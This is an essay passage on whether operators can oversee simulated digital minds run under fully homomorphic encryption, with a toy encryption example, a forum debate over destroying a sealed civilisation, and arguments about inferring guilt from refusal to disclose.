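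Large simulations may be easier to reach, because most people would have to rent the hardware to run them. The company that owns the machines could set rules, as Anthropic does. It might not know what its customers were running, but it could look or ask. A customer could stop it from looking by encrypting the computation itself.

### Computing on data that the operator can't read

A computer normally has to decrypt data before it can process it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the computer work directly on encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read.

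A toy version needs only school arithmetic. The customer chooses a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the customer adds a small even number and a multiple of 101:

- One copy of 1 becomes 1 + 6 + 707 = 714.
- Another copy of 1 becomes 1 + 4 + 505 = 510.

To decrypt a number, the customer divides it by 101 and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0.

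The machine's operator sees only 714 and 510, and multiplies them to get 364,140. The customer divides that by 101 and gets a remainder of 35, which is odd and so means 1. This is correct because 1 × 1 = 1. Adding the two numbers instead gives 1,224, which leaves a remainder of 12, an even number that means 0. This is also correct, because 1 + 1 in binary is 10, which ends in 0. Any computation can be built from additions and multiplications of this kind.

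Real systems use far larger numbers, because anyone could guess 101. They also have to keep refreshing the encrypted values, because the small even numbers grow with every step and would eventually make the answer wrong. All this makes the method much slower than ordinary computing, so running a detailed mind this way would take an enormous amount of computing power today.

The operator knows which additions and multiplications it is carrying out, but these can be the steps of a general-purpose processor, in which case the program is hidden in the encrypted data. The automated inspector that Bostrom and Shulman imagine could not read any of it. Without the key, the operator can only keep the machine running or switch it off.

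### Guilt by refusal

Members of an online forum have debated an extreme version of this problem. They imagined a civilisation living inside an encrypted computation whose keys were hidden or lost, and asked what a powerful outsider who found the machine should do. The inhabitants might be happy or in torment, and the outsider could instead use the hardware to run minds that were certainly happy.

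One participant argued for treating the sealed machine as guilty:

1. The builders could have left some limited access, or supplied a mathematical proof of what was going on inside.
2. Those with the least to hide would do so, because it would protect them from suspicion.
3. The machines that stayed sealed would then be worse on average, and outsiders would trust them less.
4. The best of the remaining builders would therefore want to prove their innocence too, and so on down the line.
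5. In the end only the builders of the very worst places would refuse, so an outsider may assume the worst about a sealed machine and destroy it.

Economists use the same reasoning about sellers who don't disclose the quality of their goods. Suppose ten owners run simulations that an outsider would score from 1 (horrible) to 10 (excellent). If all ten are sealed, the outsider assumes each one scores the average, 5.5, so the owners of 6 to 10 open theirs. The remaining five average 3, so the owners of 4 and 5 open theirs too. This continues until only the horrible one is still sealed, because its owner gains nothing by opening it.

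But this works only if owners lose nothing by opening their machines. Suppose each loses the equivalent of three points. Then 9 and 10 open theirs, followed by 8, and the process stops. The owner of 7 would be left with 4 points, which the outsider already assumes for each of the seven still sealed, even though most of those seven aren't horrible.

Many innocent people would face such burdens. A company may have trade secrets in the program, a hospital may be working with patients' records, and a dissident may live under a government that wants an excuse to search. An owner who treats digital minds well may still fear an inspector with a mistaken theory of consciousness. Others will have encryption because it came with the product, as Messenger's users do, so nothing can be inferred about them from their "refusal".

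Contented digital minds might have the strongest reasons to hide. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that pirating the software of a digital mind could amount to kidnapping, and that an attacker could wipe out a digital population and take over its hardware undamaged. Encryption would be an ordinary precaution in that world, since a thief who can read a mind can copy it, and using it would hardly be suspicious. If outsiders also destroyed any civilisation that fell below their standards, a decent one that expected to be misjudged would have another reason to seal itself off.

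The more innocent owners encrypt their computers, the less suspicious encryption is. Suppose one private computer in 10,000 contains a suffering mind, and that everyone who keeps such a mind uses encryption, as do 5% of other owners. An encrypted computer then has about a 1 in 500 chance of containing a suffering mind. That is twenty times the ordinary rate and might justify asking questions, but 499 of every 500 encrypted computers would be harmless. An encrypted computer would be more likely than not to contain a suffering mind only if fewer than one innocent owner in 10,000 used encryption.

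Zero-knowledge proofs, like those proposed for checking Apple's list, also need a precise statement to prove. "Nobody in here is suffering" isn't precise enough as long as nobody knows which programs suffer. An owner could prove something narrower, such as that the machine runs only software from an approved list, but an owner running unusual software that isn't on the list couldn't give that proof, even if everyone in the simulation were happy.

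### A right to be left alone

Other participants defended the sealed civilisation. One thought it had probably been built as a defence, and that its inhabitants should be left alone unless they were at war or agreed to interference. Another objected that destroying existing beings to replace them with happier ones would mean killing people for the sake of others who don't exist yet.

This argument is persuasive when the inhabitants chose to be sealed in, but much weaker if one person holds the key and keeps everyone else inside against their will. As a critic in the same debate pointed out, a society that oppresses some of its members can't invoke self-determination on their behalf.

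That reply supports rescuing the prisoners but not destroying the machine, which would kill them because their jailer refused to cooperate. With a privately owned computer, it would be fairer to put pressure on the owner. For example, a judge could order the owner to hand over the key when there is other evidence of abuse.

One participant proposed a rescue by the operator, who can add to an encrypted computation while running it. In the toy version, the plain number 1 decrypts to 1, so the operator can mix in its own values without knowing the secret. In principle, the operator could add an inspector that runs alongside the hidden program, examines it from within and changes what happens there. Another participant wondered how anyone could fit an inspector into a world whose format they didn't know.

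Even if that worked, the inspector's findings would come out encrypted like everything else. The inspector could change anything in the simulation, and the operator would never learn whether it had freed a prisoner or wrecked the lives of happy people.
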